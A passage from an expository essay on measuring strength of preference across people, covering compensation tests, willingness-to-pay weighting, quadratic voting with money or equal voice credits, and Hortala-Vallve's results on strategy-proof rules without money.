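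If Bob rounds 8, 9 and 10 all to 10, no shifting or stretching of his answers can separate the three again. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no sign in their experiment that people put the numbers out of order. But their task made people think about all eleven numbers, and they dropped those who failed a comprehension check, who may well be the most likely to round.

### The same circle and the same feeling

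Benjamin and colleagues avoid calling the common score a person's true well-being. They assume that people use the scale to rate their own lives the same way they use it, on average, for the calibration questions. They estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use carry over from one topic to another, so this assumption is only partly right.

The correction would leave Robbins's question open even if it were exactly right. Suppose Ann and Bob rate every circle identically and both rate their lives 8. The correction leaves both scores at 8. But Ann may still feel everything twice as strongly as Bob, as Jevons imagined, and each may use 10 for the most they themselves could feel. We cannot check this the way we check ratings of circles, because we cannot give Ann and Bob the same feeling to rate.

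Questions about imagined lives come closer to feelings, but using them for calibration can remove the difference we want to measure. Suppose we ask Ann and Bob how satisfied they would be if they lost their sight, and Ann says 2 while Bob says 5. If we use this as a calibration question, we treat the gap as a difference in how they use numbers and correct for it, even though Ann may mind losing her sight more than Bob would. Benjamin and colleagues reduce this risk by asking about narrower things, such as how good a person's memory is, but we also learn less from those answers about how much things matter to people.

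Life satisfaction scores can also miss a preference altogether. If Ann wants the park only for the sake of the local children, she might report the same life satisfaction whichever option the council chose, and even a perfectly calibrated survey would record that she had no stake in the decision.

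## Money as the common measure of preference strength

If Ann would give 40 dollars to see the park built for the local children, her willingness to pay reflects a concern that a life satisfaction survey might miss. Money also seems to avoid the trouble with survey scales, because a dollar buys the same things for Ann and Bob even though they may mean different things by a 7. Economists came to rely on money after 1939, when they wanted a way to judge policies that would survive Robbins's objection.

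### Gains large enough to cover the losses

In 1846 Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain. Bread became cheaper and landowners lost income. Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call this a net gain to the community only if they treated everyone involved as equal in some sense, which Robbins thought they had no scientific grounds to do. Kaldor replied the next year that economists did not need to compare different people's satisfaction. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* somewhat arbitrarily dates the start of the "new" welfare economics to his short note.

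Economists could already approve some policies without comparing people by using the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The criterion requires only each person's own ranking, but hardly any policy meets it. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that ordinary reforms change prices, and every change in price hurts either the buyers or the sellers. Economists also can't use the criterion to decide who should have what. If Bob owns everything, nobody can help Ann without taking something from Bob, so by this standard the economy is already at an optimum.

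Hicks compared the economist's task to taking a temperature with a huge number of thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist could use her own thermometer instead, meaning her personal view of what is good for society, but he thought that was a job for prophets and social reformers. She could also add up the readings, as Marshall and Pigou had done, but she would have to weight them. He saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another, and he called equal weights "just one possible system of weights like the rest".

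He preferred Kaldor's proposal, which was to ask whether the winners from a change could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose repeal is worth 100 pounds a year to the villagers who buy bread and costs the landowner 60. The buyers could pay him 60 and keep 40, so repeal passes the test. Kaldor thought showing this was enough for an economist to recommend a reform, and that whether the buyers should actually pay the landowner was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

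Hicks later reversed the test, as Just, Schmitz and Zerbe explain in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012). In his version, a change passes unless people could do better still by keeping the existing arrangement and sharing things out differently. In the village, the landowner would have to bribe the buyers to give up repeal. They would want at least 100 pounds and he would offer at most 60, so repeal passes this test too.

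### A change and its undoing can both pass

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass Kaldor's test, and that undoing the change can then pass it too. Just and colleagues discuss a small example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, applied here to Ann and Bob. Both would rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either.

| | Before the change | After the change |
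|---|---|---|
| Bob | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ann | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

The change makes Ann better off and Bob worse off. But Ann could give Bob one of her two units of cotton. Bob would then have one unit of each, which he prefers to the two units of wheat he started with. Ann would have one unit of cotton, as she did before, so the change passes.

Now suppose the change has happened without compensation, and somebody proposes to undo it. Bob would gain and Ann would lose, but Bob could give Ann one of his two units of wheat. She would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would have one unit of wheat, as he does now. Undoing the change therefore passes the test too.

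The compensation test can approve both a change and its reversal because it compares every possible division of the goods in one situation with the actual division in the other. Scitovsky called this result absurd and proposed running the test in both directions. He would prefer the new situation only if the change passes the test and reversing it fails.

Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that even Scitovsky's test depends too much on how goods happen to be divided. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* illustrates the problem with two situations that differ only in who has what. The test ranks only one of them above a third situation, although redistribution could turn either into the other. Samuelson wanted to compare all the possible divisions of goods in one situation with all those in another. That rules out reversals, but it leaves many changes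 unranked.

Just and colleagues think that reversals matter little in practice. They show that if technology stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, meaning one that people buy less of as they become richer. If technology changes, a reversal requires that the economy can now produce more of some goods but less of others, as with wheat and cotton here. Most new technology and public works expand what people can produce without this kind of loss. No reversal can occur if the winners actually compensate the losers.

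This is a fair defence of the test for an ordinary road or bridge. But officials usually add up sums of money without working out who could hand over which goods, which causes a similar problem when a change affects prices. In 1974 the economist Robin Boadway compared two efficient ways of dividing the same goods between two people. Moving from either to the other produced money gains larger than the losses, although the total quantity of goods was unchanged. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law notes that this contradiction cannot arise if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume.

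### Compensation that nobody pays

Even without reversals, the test does not avoid comparing people. If the buyers pay the landowner his 60 pounds, nobody loses and the Pareto criterion is enough to call repeal an improvement. If they keep the money, he is 60 pounds worse off, and anyone who still calls repeal an improvement must think the buyers' gain of 100 pounds outweighs his loss. This judgment ranks different people's claims by giving every pound the same weight, whoever gains or loses it. Hicks had rejected equal weights as arbitrary when economists applied them to satisfaction.

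Losers gain nothing from winners' ability to compensate them unless the winners actually pay. Suppose Bob takes Ann's bicycle, which is worth 100 dollars to him and 60 to her. He could give her 60 dollars and still be better off, so the theft passes Kaldor's test. Most people would say that Bob should either pay Ann or return the bicycle, and that his ability to pay does not justify the theft.

Hicks himself wrote that reforms carried out without compensation had left "a roll of victims". He advised economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating the people it hurts, and to reject it if the gains were too small to cover the cost of compensation, including any production lost to higher taxes. An economist who follows this advice stays close to the Pareto criterion. Governments' cost-benefit analysis usually adds up what people would pay and leaves out the compensation.

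Some defenders reply that gains and losses even out over many policies. A landowner who loses from cheap grain may gain from the next railway, so nearly everyone ends up ahead if governments always choose the policy with the largest total gain. That would be a good argument if winning were unrelated to wealth, but the amount people would pay depends on how much money they have, so poor people's claims count for less in every decision.

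### Why equal stakes count for more when the rich hold them

Let *u* be the utility that Ann would gain if the council built the park, and let *b* be her marginal utility of money, which is the utility she gets from one more dollar. If she pays *t* dollars for the park, she gives up about *bt* of utility, as long as *t* is small enough that *b* hardly changes. She is willing to pay until *bt* equals *u*, so the most she would pay is

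*t* = *u*/*b*.

Suppose again that each person's utility from money is the natural logarithm of their income, so *b* is 1 divided by income. Ann earns 10,000 dollars and Bob earns 100,000. If each of them has 0.004 units of utility at stake, Ann would pay 40 dollars and Bob 400. If instead Ann would pay 40 dollars for the park and Bob 200 for the car park, she has 0.004 units at stake and he has 0.002. Bob would then pay five times as much as Ann, although he has half as much utility at stake.

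If Ann and Bob swapped incomes but kept their stakes, Ann would pay 400 dollars and Bob 20, and the park would have the larger total. The philosopher Ben Laurence and the economist Itai Sher made the same point in 2017 about same-sex marriage. Moving enough money from one side of that dispute to the other could change which side would pay more in total, without anyone changing their mind about marriage.

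Adding up willingness to pay therefore means adding up each person's utility weighted by 1/*b*. With logarithmic utility, the weight is the person's income, so Bob counts ten times as much as Ann. The economists Glick and Lozada argue that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics favours wealthy people or firms, often because the definition depends on who owns what to begin with.

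Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by five multiplies both *u* and *b* by five, so the amount she would pay stays the same. Willingness to pay resembles the range rule in this respect, but it sets the value of a dollar, rather than each person's whole range, to 1 for everybody. (A related money measure had no common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense.) Someone who rejects all comparisons between people cannot call the sum biased, as we saw with Bob's 200 dollars. They can add up dollars, but they cannot use the total to judge who cares more, or say that two people who would pay the same amount care equally.

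### A price for votes

A council that wanted to use willingness to pay would first have to find out how much each resident would pay. Asking them does not work, because a resident who would pay 10 dollars for a park can claim 100 if nobody will collect the money. Charging people for votes makes exaggeration expensive, but the price has to rise with the number of votes a person buys. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl 2015) explains why the total charge should be the square of that number.

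When votes are sold at a flat price, whoever cares most in dollar terms decides for everybody. Suppose each vote costs one dollar, and one resident would gain 1,000 dollars from a project while another would lose 50. Each believes that every vote they buy raises their chance of getting their way by one percentage point. A vote is then worth 10 dollars to the first resident, who buys many, and 50 cents to the second, who buys none. Thirty people like the second resident would lose 1,500 dollars in total, more than the first would gain, but they would still buy no votes and the project would go ahead.

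Suppose instead that *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, and that the council returns the money to all residents in equal shares. Let *W* be a voter's willingness to pay, and let *p* be the pivotality, the chance that one more vote changes the result. Buying *v* votes brings an expected benefit of *pWv* dollars and costs *v*². The next small fraction of a vote adds benefit at a rate of *pW* and cost at a rate of 2*v*, so the voter keeps buying until the two are equal:

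*v* = *pW*/2.

With *p* at one per cent, the resident who would gain 1,000 dollars buys 5 votes for 25 dollars. Each person who would lose 50 dollars buys a quarter of a vote for about 6 cents. Twenty of them together match the first resident's 5 votes, and thirty outvote him 7.5 to 5. If everyone has the same *p*, each person's votes are proportional to their willingness to pay, so the side that would pay more in total wins. Neither the council nor the voters need to know what other people would pay.

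This works because the price of each extra vote rises in step with the number a person has already bought. The first vote costs 1 dollar, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7, so someone who cares twice as much in dollar terms stops at about twice as many votes.

In *Quadratic Voting* (2018), the statistician Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl consider every smooth price that is the same for votes on either side and rises with the number of votes at a rate that never falls. They assume that everyone has the same pivotality, and look for prices that give victory to the side with the larger total value for any number of voters, any set of values and any pivotality. They prove that the only such prices are *kv*², where *v* is the number of votes and *k* is a positive constant.

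Let *f*(*W*) be the number of votes that a person buys when the outcome is worth *W* to them. Suppose that one voter would pay *x* + *y* for a proposal, and that two others would pay *x* and *y* to stop it. If the side with the greater total value is always to win, the votes must balance here, because otherwise the side with more votes would still win if its value were slightly lower. Therefore *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for every *x* and *y*. An increasing function can satisfy this only if votes are proportional to value. Since people buy votes until the marginal cost equals the marginal benefit, the marginal cost must be proportional to the number of votes, which is true only of a quadratic price.

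In Laurence and Sher's example with three voters, Ann and Bob would each pay 1 dollar to stop a proposal, and Carol would pay 3 dollars to see it pass. Under majority rule the proposal fails by two votes to one, although Carol would pay more than Ann and Bob together. In a second case, Ann and Bob would each pay 2 dollars, so they should win because together they would pay more than Carol.

| Price of *v* votes | Votes are proportional to | Ann and Bob 1 dollar each, Carol 3 | Ann and Bob 2 dollars each, Carol 3 |
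|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.5 | *W*² | Carol wins, 9 to 2 | Carol wins, 9 to 8 |
| *v*² | *W* | Carol wins, 3 to 2 | Ann and Bob win, 4 to 3 |
| *v*³ | √*W* | Ann and Bob win, 2 to 1.73 | Ann and Bob win, 2.83 to 1.73 |

If *v* votes cost *v*^1.5, Carol wins the second case although the others are willing to pay more. She loses the first case at a price of *v*³, although she is willing to pay more than the others. As the exponent falls towards 1, the voter with the strongest preference decides every outcome. As it grows without limit, everyone buys one vote and the result is majority rule. Lalley and Weyl describe the squared price as the best point between dictatorship and majority rule.

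The argument depends on everyone having the same pivotality. Lalley and Weyl report that in large populations this is approximately true for almost all voters, if they act rationally and their values are independent, and that the losses from differences in pivotality fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, examines what happens when these conditions fail. People who strongly favour the underdog may take their own feelings as a sign that others share them, expect a closer race than the favourite's supporters do, and buy more votes for each dollar they have at stake. In the cases he calculates, the resulting loss never exceeds 5 per cent, where 100 per cent means getting every decision wrong.

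Secret agreements between voters are a greater danger. Suppose that ten people would each pay 10 dollars for a proposal. Acting separately, each buys 5*p* votes, for a total of 50*p*. If they agree to act for the group, each counts the whole 100 dollars at stake and buys 50*p* votes, for a total of 500*p*. The group therefore has ten times its proper influence. Weyl estimates that in an electorate the size of California's, three to seven voters with extreme preferences could cause trouble if nobody else expected them to collude. He thinks the danger is smaller in practice, partly because each member would often be tempted to let the others pay. His calculations are approximations, not full proofs, so they are better evidence that the rule degrades slowly than of exactly how many conspirators it could withstand.

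### Bought votes and total utility

Carol's victory over Ann and Bob looks like a success for quadratic voting, and Laurence and Sher consider two reasons for thinking so. One is that everybody could be better off, since each of the three would gain a third of a dollar if the proposal passed and Carol paid Ann and Bob 4/3 dollars each. But nobody makes that payment, and the refund from the sale of votes is not designed to replace it, so this is Kaldor's argument again. The other reason is that Carol's 3 dollars represent more utility than the 2 dollars on the other side. That is true if a dollar is worth the same to all three. If a dollar is worth five times as much to Ann and Bob as to Carol, they lose 10 units of utility in total and she gains only 3.

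A rich voter with the same stake as a poor one buys more votes, since votes are proportional to *u*/*b*. Laurence and Sher prove that no price for votes that ignores wealth always selects the option with the larger total utility. By the uniqueness theorem, only a quadratic price always selects that option when *b* is the same for everyone, so a price that works in every case must be quadratic. But a quadratic price selects the wrong option in some cases where *b* differs, so no such price exists.

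We could try to correct for wealth by charging (*k*/*b*)*v*² dollars for *v* votes. Each dollar spent lowers a voter's utility by *b* units, so buying the votes lowers it by *kv*² units whatever the voter's income, and people buy votes in proportion to *u*. With logarithmic utility, the price of a given number of votes is the same share of everyone's income. If one vote costs 0.01 per cent of a person's income, Ann pays 1 dollar for one vote and 4 for two, while Bob pays 10 and 40. Laurence and Sher show that, among prices that can depend on *b*, only this kind always maximises total utility.

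But to set the price, the council would have to know how much a dollar is worth to Ann relative to Bob, which is the comparison that money was supposed to make unnecessary. If Robbins's visitor persuaded the council that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from everything, including money, it would have to sell them votes at a tenth of the price. Laurence and Sher regard the marginal utility of money as largely a question of values, which observing people's choices cannot settle. They think that a country's basic voting rules should not depend on a contested judgement, and that many people would find any wealth test for voting offensive, even one that favours the poor.

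Without the correction, quadratic voting may still do better than majority rule. Laurence and Sher prove that it always maximises total utility when people's views are unrelated to their wealth. Suppose that there are 80 poor voters and 20 rich ones, and *b* is five times as high for the poor. In each group, a quarter of the voters would gain 8 units of utility from a proposal and the rest would lose 2. The poor would gain a net 40 units and the rich a net 10. Majority rule rejects the proposal by 75 votes to 25. Under quadratic voting, the poor cast a net 40/5 = 8 votes in favour and the rich a net 10, in the same units, so the proposal passes. The rich have too much influence, but it does no harm because both groups favour the proposal on balance.

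The result changes if the issue divides the rich from the poor. Suppose a proposal takes 1 unit of utility from each of the 20 rich voters and gives *g* units to each of the 80 poor voters. Total utility rises if 80*g* is more than 20, or *g* is more than 0.25. The poor always win a majority vote. If votes are bought, the rich buy 20 and the poor buy 80*g*/5 = 16*g*, so the poor win only if *g* is more than 1.25.

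| Gain to each poor voter | Total gain, against a loss of 20 | Majority rule | Bought votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | Passes, wrongly | Fails, 1.6 to 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | Passes | Fails wrongly, 8 to 20 |
| 1 | 80 | Passes | Fails wrongly, 16 to 20 |
| 1.5 | 120 | Passes | Passes, 24 to 20 |

Majority rule gives the wrong result when *g* is below 0.25, because a large majority with little at stake defeats a minority with more at stake. Vote buying gives the wrong result when *g* is between 0.25 and 1.25, and its mistakes can be larger. In this example, majority rule can lower total utility by at most 20 units, while vote buying can block a proposal that would raise it by nearly 80. How often either mistake would happen depends on which issues come up, and Laurence and Sher think nobody knows enough about that to say which system is better overall for total utility.

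Posner and Weyl's main practical example is California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, which voters passed by 52 per cent to 48. They assume that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender voters, about 4 per cent of the electorate, would have paid 20,000 dollars each on average to stop the ban. Among other voters, supporters outnumbered opponents by 8 per cent of the electorate, and Posner and Weyl assume that these extra supporters would have paid 6,000 dollars each to pass it. If each vote had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the result, the first group would have bought 10 votes each and the extra supporters 3. For every 100 voters, that makes 40 votes against the ban and 24 for it.

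But if the same opponents had been poorer and would have paid only 10,000 dollars each, they would have had 20 votes to the supporters' 24, and the ban would have passed. Posner and Weyl accept that their system would not have protected gay and lesbian Californians if they had been too few or too poor. They reply that no voting system guarantees rights, and that theirs would at least count strong preferences.

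They also give several reasons why the rich would have less power than one might fear. The rich are often on both sides of an issue. A single rich person would have to spend more than a million dollars to outvote 1,000 poor people with one vote each. The council would also return the money from vote sales in equal shares, so rich voters would in effect pay poor ones for influence.

These points are weaker when the rich agree with one another. In the polarised example with a gain of 1 for each poor voter, each rich voter buys only five times as many votes as a poor one, so nobody has to spend a fortune. The refunds are also small compared with what people lose. In one of Posner and Weyl's examples, a voter who loses 400 dollars from a project pays 4 dollars for her votes and gets 28 back. And if poor voters care most about an issue, they buy more votes and pay more than they get back. Laurence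 and Sher object that pricing votes gives citizens unequal opportunities to influence the law, whatever the effect on total utility.

### Leaving fairness to the tax system

Weyl has answered the charge of bias by appealing to the theory of optimal taxation. The argument goes back to 1979, when Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued that concerns about distribution should affect taxes but not the choice or design of public programmes, and the economist Louis Kaplow later extended it. On this view, a government should choose the projects with the largest total willingness to pay and use the income tax to help the poor.

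Suppose a park is worth 40 dollars to everyone who earns 10,000 and 400 to everyone who earns 100,000, and that there is one person at each income. The park costs 220 dollars. If each person pays half the cost, the poorer one loses 70 dollars and the richer one gains 290. Total willingness to pay exceeds the cost, but with logarithmic utility the poorer person loses more than twice as much utility as the richer person gains. The government could instead raise taxes by 40 dollars at the lower income and 400 at the higher one. People at each income would then be exactly as well off as before, so nobody would have a new reason to work less, and the government would have 220 dollars left to share after paying for the park. With the right taxes, a project can make everybody better off if total willingness to pay is high enough.

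This argument is sound, but it applies only to compensation that the government actually pays. It also requires that people with the same income value the project equally. If Ann and Bob earn the same and disagree about the park, an income tax cannot take money from the winner to compensate the loser, because it taxes them both the same amount.

Weyl makes a stronger claim that does not require a tax change with each project. If the income tax is optimal by utilitarian standards, the government has already raised taxes on the rich to the point where taking one more dollar from them would not increase total utility. An extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, but the chance to earn it encourages people to become rich, and they then pay taxes that help the poor. On this account, a dollar is worth the same to society whoever gets it, so the policy with the larger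 total willingness to pay also has the larger total utility. Weyl does not think actual taxes are optimal, but he considers those in rich countries close enough for the argument to hold approximately.

Laurence and Sher doubt that any country's taxes are that close to the utilitarian best, and they ask how close would be close enough. They add that the argument may hold for small policies but fail for large ones, which voters also have to decide. A voting system has to work in bad times as well as good, and a country with nearly ideal taxes today might not have them later. These replies seem convincing, especially the last.

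The defence also depends on a comparison between people. Economists can call an income tax optimal only after deciding, as Mirrlees did, how much a dollar matters to people at different incomes. Someone who accepts Robbins's objection cannot use this defence to show that dollars measure strength of preference, because it requires knowledge that Robbins said nobody had.

Suppose that voters use bought votes to decide on a tax that would move 1,000 dollars from Bob to Ann. Ann would pay up to 1,000 dollars for the transfer and Bob would pay up to 1,000 dollars to stop it, so their votes would cancel out, even if the money would help her much more than him. Posner and Weyl see an advantage in this, since the rich could not use bought votes simply to take money from the poor. But the poor could not use them to get money from the rich either, unless enough rich people wanted to give it.

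Posner and Weyl reply that voters would support a good deal of redistribution as insurance, because most people face some risk of losing their jobs or their health and would pay to protect themselves. Laurence and Sher answer that this argument fully succeeds only if everyone faces the same risks, in which case voters would agree and any voting rule would work. People who were born poor have already suffered the bad luck that others might want to insure against, and their willingness to pay for help is low because they are poor.

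Posner and Weyl offer an alternative for readers who still think the rich would have too much power. The government would give voters equal amounts of voice credits, an artificial currency for buying votes, so a person's wealth would no longer affect how many votes they could buy.

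## Equal budgets of votes as the common measure

Under Posner and Weyl's alternative, the council gives every resident the same number of voice credits, say 100, and casting *v* votes still takes *v*² credits. Residents cannot buy more credits or use them for anything but votes. *Impartiality and democracy* points out that philosophers still mostly argue about selling votes for money, while voting theorists have moved on to credits of this kind.

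Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, think that a fixed-budget version of quadratic voting is most likely to be used in practice. Under their rule, the squares of a person's votes may add up to at most the budget *B*. Someone who casts 4 votes for one proposal, 3 against another and 1 for a third uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits.

### How a voter spends a budget

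Suppose the council puts several yes-or-no questions on one ballot. A voter's stake *uₖ* in issue *k* is how much more utility she gets if the issue goes her way. Suppose also that each extra vote raises her chance of winning by the same amount, *p*, on every issue.

The next small fraction of a vote on issue *k* adds benefit at a rate of *puₖ* and uses up credits at a rate of 2*vₖ*. A credit spent there therefore brings her *puₖ*/2*vₖ* of utility. If credits brought more on one issue than on another, she could gain by moving some across, so she spends until they bring the same amount everywhere. Call that amount λ. Then

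*vₖ* = *puₖ*/2λ.

Her votes are proportional to her stakes, and since their squares must add up to *B*,

*vₖ* = √*B* · *uₖ*/‖*u*‖,

where ‖*u*‖ is the square root of the sum of her squared stakes. If Ann has a stake of 4 in the park and 3 in keeping the library open, ‖*u*‖ is 5. With 100 credits she casts 8 votes for the park and 6 for the library, which cost 64 and 36.

The chance *p* has dropped out, so Ann doesn't need to know it, but it must be the same on every issue. If she thought a vote on the library was twice as likely to change the result, she would cast 5.5 votes on the park and 8.3 on the library. The council could not tell from her ballot whether she cared more about the library or only expected a closer vote on it.

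Doubling all of Ann's stakes also doubles ‖*u*‖, so she casts exactly the same votes. An equal budget is therefore a normalisation rule. When votes cost money, a voter buys *pu*/2*b* of them, where *b* is her marginal utility of money. With an equal budget of credits, *b* is replaced by λ, the marginal utility of a credit, which equals *p*‖*u*‖/2√*B*. A credit is therefore worth little to people who have little at stake on the ballot, just as a dollar is worth little to people who have many dollars.

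The budget is the equal variance rule of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues in another form. A ballot with three issues has eight possible combinations of results. For a voter with a stake of 10 in each issue, one combination lies 15 above her average, three lie 5 above it, three lie 5 below it and one lies 15 below it. The standard deviation is 8.66, or half of ‖*u*‖, and this ratio holds for any stakes. Dividing by ‖*u*‖ therefore gives every voter the same variance when all eight combinations are weighted equally.

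Credits reveal strength of preference only when people have something else to spend them on. With only one issue on the ballot, everyone spends all 100 credits on it, so the result is the same as in a majority vote, as it was under the range rule with two options.

### Winning with a tenth of the stake

Suppose Ann has a stake of 10 in each of three issues. Bob opposes her on the first, where his stake is 1, and doesn't care about the other two.

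| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's stake | 10 for | 10 for | 10 for | |
| Ann's votes | 5.77 for | 5.77 for | 5.77 for | 100 |
| Bob's stake | 1 against | 0 | 0 | |
| Bob's votes | 10 against | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Bob wins the first issue by 10 votes to 5.77 with a tenth of Ann's stake, and he would have won with a hundredth or a millionth. His ballot looks like that of someone who gave up all his influence on other issues for one cause, but he had no use for that influence.

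Someone with equal stakes in *n* issues casts √(*B*/*n*) votes on each. With 100 credits, that is 5 votes each on four issues, or 2 votes each on 25. A resident who cares about only one issue casts 10 votes on it and cancels out five opponents who spread their credits equally over 25 issues, even if each of the five has more at stake in that issue than he does. People with many concerns cast more votes in total (Ann casts 17.3 and Bob 10), but fewer on any one issue.

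If votes cost money and Ann and Bob had the same income, Ann would buy ten times as many votes on the first issue as Bob. Bob could outvote her only if a dollar were worth less than a tenth as much to him as to her. Equal credits remove the advantage of being rich but favor people who care about few issues.

Robbins would object that "a tenth of Ann's stake" already assumes a common unit. If that phrase is meaningless, the result is not a mistake, but the council can no longer say that the votes went to whoever cared more, so it can't call the result a success.

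### What else is on the ballot

Ann's votes on the park depend on everything else the council asks her about. Suppose the ballot covers only the plot and the library. Ann has a stake of 4 in the park, and Bob has a stake of 3 in the car park. Both want the library to stay open, Ann with a stake of 3 and Bob with a stake of 4. Then somebody adds a proposal to close the swimming pool. Ann has a stake of 12 in stopping it, and Bob doesn't mind either way.

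| | Plot | Library | Pool | Winner on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two issues: Ann's votes | 8 for the park | 6 | | |
| Two issues: Bob's votes | 6 for the car park | 8 | | Park |
| Three issues: Ann's votes | 3.1 for the park | 2.3 | 9.2 | |
| Three issues: Bob's votes | 6 for the car park | 8 | 0 | Car park |

Nobody's preferences about the plot have changed, but Ann's ‖*u*‖ has risen from 5 to 13, so the same stake in the park now gets her fewer votes. The same thing happened under the range rule, when adding the very bad option D shrank Ann's other preferences to fit her scale.

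Bob therefore has a reason to propose closing the pool even if he does not want it closed. A reader of the economist Steven Landsburg's blog post *Quadratic Voting: A Pre-Primer* (2018) imagined the tactic in the United States Congress. The majority party proposes a bill to double the taxes of the other party's supporters, who use many of their credits to defeat it. The majority then changes a semicolon and proposes the bill again, and the minority runs out of credits first. A council could limit repeated proposals, but somebody would have to decide when two proposals were the same.

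Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting with a fixed budget satisfies a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which seems to contradict the example of the pool. Their version covers a single election with several candidates and assumes that when a new candidate joins, people change only their votes on that candidate. Someone who has spent her whole budget can't do this, because to vote on the newcomer she must take votes away from the others. Their condition therefore excludes the case that causes the problem in the pool example.

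### The assumption that a credit is worth the same to everyone

Lalley and Weyl proved their theorem about quadratic prices for a model in which voters buy votes with voice credits rather than dollars. Each voter has a large stock of credits to spend on many small decisions, and the value of a decision to her is the number of credits she would give up to get her way. They assume somebody has distributed the credits in a way "considered fair by the relevant society", for instance equally. They define the socially best outcome of a decision as the one with the larger total value in credits.

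This definition serves as an interpersonal comparison. It stipulates that a credit represents as much preference for Ann as for Bob, which the theorem does not show.

In the example with three issues, ‖*u*‖ is 17.3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, so a credit is worth 17.3 times as much to her as to him. Measured in credits, Bob's stake in the first issue is 1.73 times as large as Ann's, so by Lalley and Weyl's definition his victory is the best result for society. Bob may not fit their model, because he cares about one issue and they assume many small ones. But if he had a tenth of Ann's stake in every issue, however many there were, he would match her vote for vote on all of them.

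Landsburg, who describes a version with 100 credits a year, wrote that "what matters is not the currency, but the pricing scheme". A quadratic price does make each voter's votes proportional to her own stakes in any currency, but the currency also affects the result, because it determines how many votes different people cast for the same stake. With dollars and equal incomes, Ann beats Bob by ten to one on the first issue, and with credits she loses.

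A society might still consider equal credits fair for the same reason it considers one vote each fair, without supposing that the credits measure anything. This position is respectable and resembles the fairness defence of the range rule. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, point out that it is much easier to give people equal points than to distribute wealth equitably. They find the results of equal points attractive when everything at stake is a public good, since differences in wealth then have no influence.

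Keeping budgets equal means forbidding some trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose Bob would sell his credits for 20 dollars and Ann would pay 50 for them. The council has to forbid the sale, because otherwise wealthier people could again buy more votes. Adding up benefits in points gives the same result as adding them up in dollars only if a point is worth the same number of dollars to everyone, and Tideman and Plassmann think no government could plausibly know enough to ensure that.

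### What any rule without money can use

Hortala-Vallve (2004), in *Qualitative Voting*, proved that no strategy-proof rule can detect that Ann's stake is ten times Bob's if no money changes hands. A rule is strategy-proof if reporting your true stakes is best for you whatever other people report. He considered every rule that takes people's reported stakes in a set of yes-or-no issues and gives each issue some chance of passing.

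Suppose Ann's stakes are (10, 10, 10) and Cara's are (1, 1, 1). They would make the same choice between any two lotteries over the results, because multiplying all of a person's stakes by ten doesn't change which lottery she prefers. If one report brought a better lottery than the other, both women would choose it, so the two reports must lead to equally good results. Hortala-Vallve proves something stronger: apart from borderline cases, each issue must have the same chance of passing under both reports. The rule can respond to the ratios between a voter's stakes but not to their size.

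It follows that a strategy-proof rule without money cannot always pick the option with the larger total utility, and that any such rule could be run as a points ballot, on which everyone divides the same number of points among the issues. Hortala-Vallve compares the points to paper money, which has no value except in exchange. A council that wants honest reports and will not use money therefore has to choose some version of equal budgets, even if it is as crude as majority rule.

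Hortala-Vallve describes these rules as making no interpersonal comparisons of utility, but adds that combining people's preferences requires some comparison between them, based on how each person weighs her own issues against each other. This agrees with Baccelli's argument about the Borda count. A rule that compares Ann's ratios with Bob's is comparing the two people, though not how strongly they feel.

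His other main theorem is that no strategy-proof rule that responds to intensity satisfies unanimity, the condition that an issue must pass if everybody wants it to pass and fail if everybody wants it to fail. The ballot on the plot and the library shows the source of the difficulty. Bob spent 64 of his credits on keeping the library open, which Ann also wanted. If he had known that, he could have put all 100 into the car park and beaten her by 10 votes to 8.

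The council might try to strike out the issues on which everybody agrees, but people could then gain by pretending to agree or disagree. With two voters and two issues, the proof takes a few steps:

1. Ann always wants the park and Bob always wants the car park. If both want the library open, it stays open, and only the plot is in dispute. With one issue left there are no ratios to respond to, so the park's chance must be a fixed number, *q*. If both want the library closed, the park's chance is likewise a fixed number, *r*.
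2. Suppose Bob wants the library open. If some report from Ann could push the park's chance above *q*, then an Ann who also wanted the library open, but cared far more about the park, would make that report even if it were false. So no report of hers can push the chance above *q*. By the same reasoning, when Ann wants the library open, no report of Bob's can push the chance below *q*.
3. The same holds for *r* when the other person wants the library closed.
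4. If Ann wants the library open and Bob wants it closed, the park's chance is therefore at least *q* and at most *r*. If Ann wants it closed and Bob wants it open, the chance is at least *r* and at most *q*. Both can be true only if *q* and *r* are equal, and then the park's chance is the same however strongly anybody feels.

Hortala-Vallve extends this to any number of voters and issues. He also shows which voting rules are possible if a council gives up unanimity and accepts lotteries. In one of his rules for two voters, an issue passes with a chance of ½ + ¼(*x* + *y*), where *x* and *y* are the two people's stakes in it, each divided by that person's ‖*u*‖ and negative if they are against. Under this rule, Ann and Bob have no reason to lie, whatever they know about each other. In the ballot on the plot and the library, the park wins with a chance of 0.55 and the library stays open with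 a chance of 0.85. A council would probably not agree to a rule that gives the library a 15 per cent chance of closing when both voters want it open.

### Other ways to ration influence

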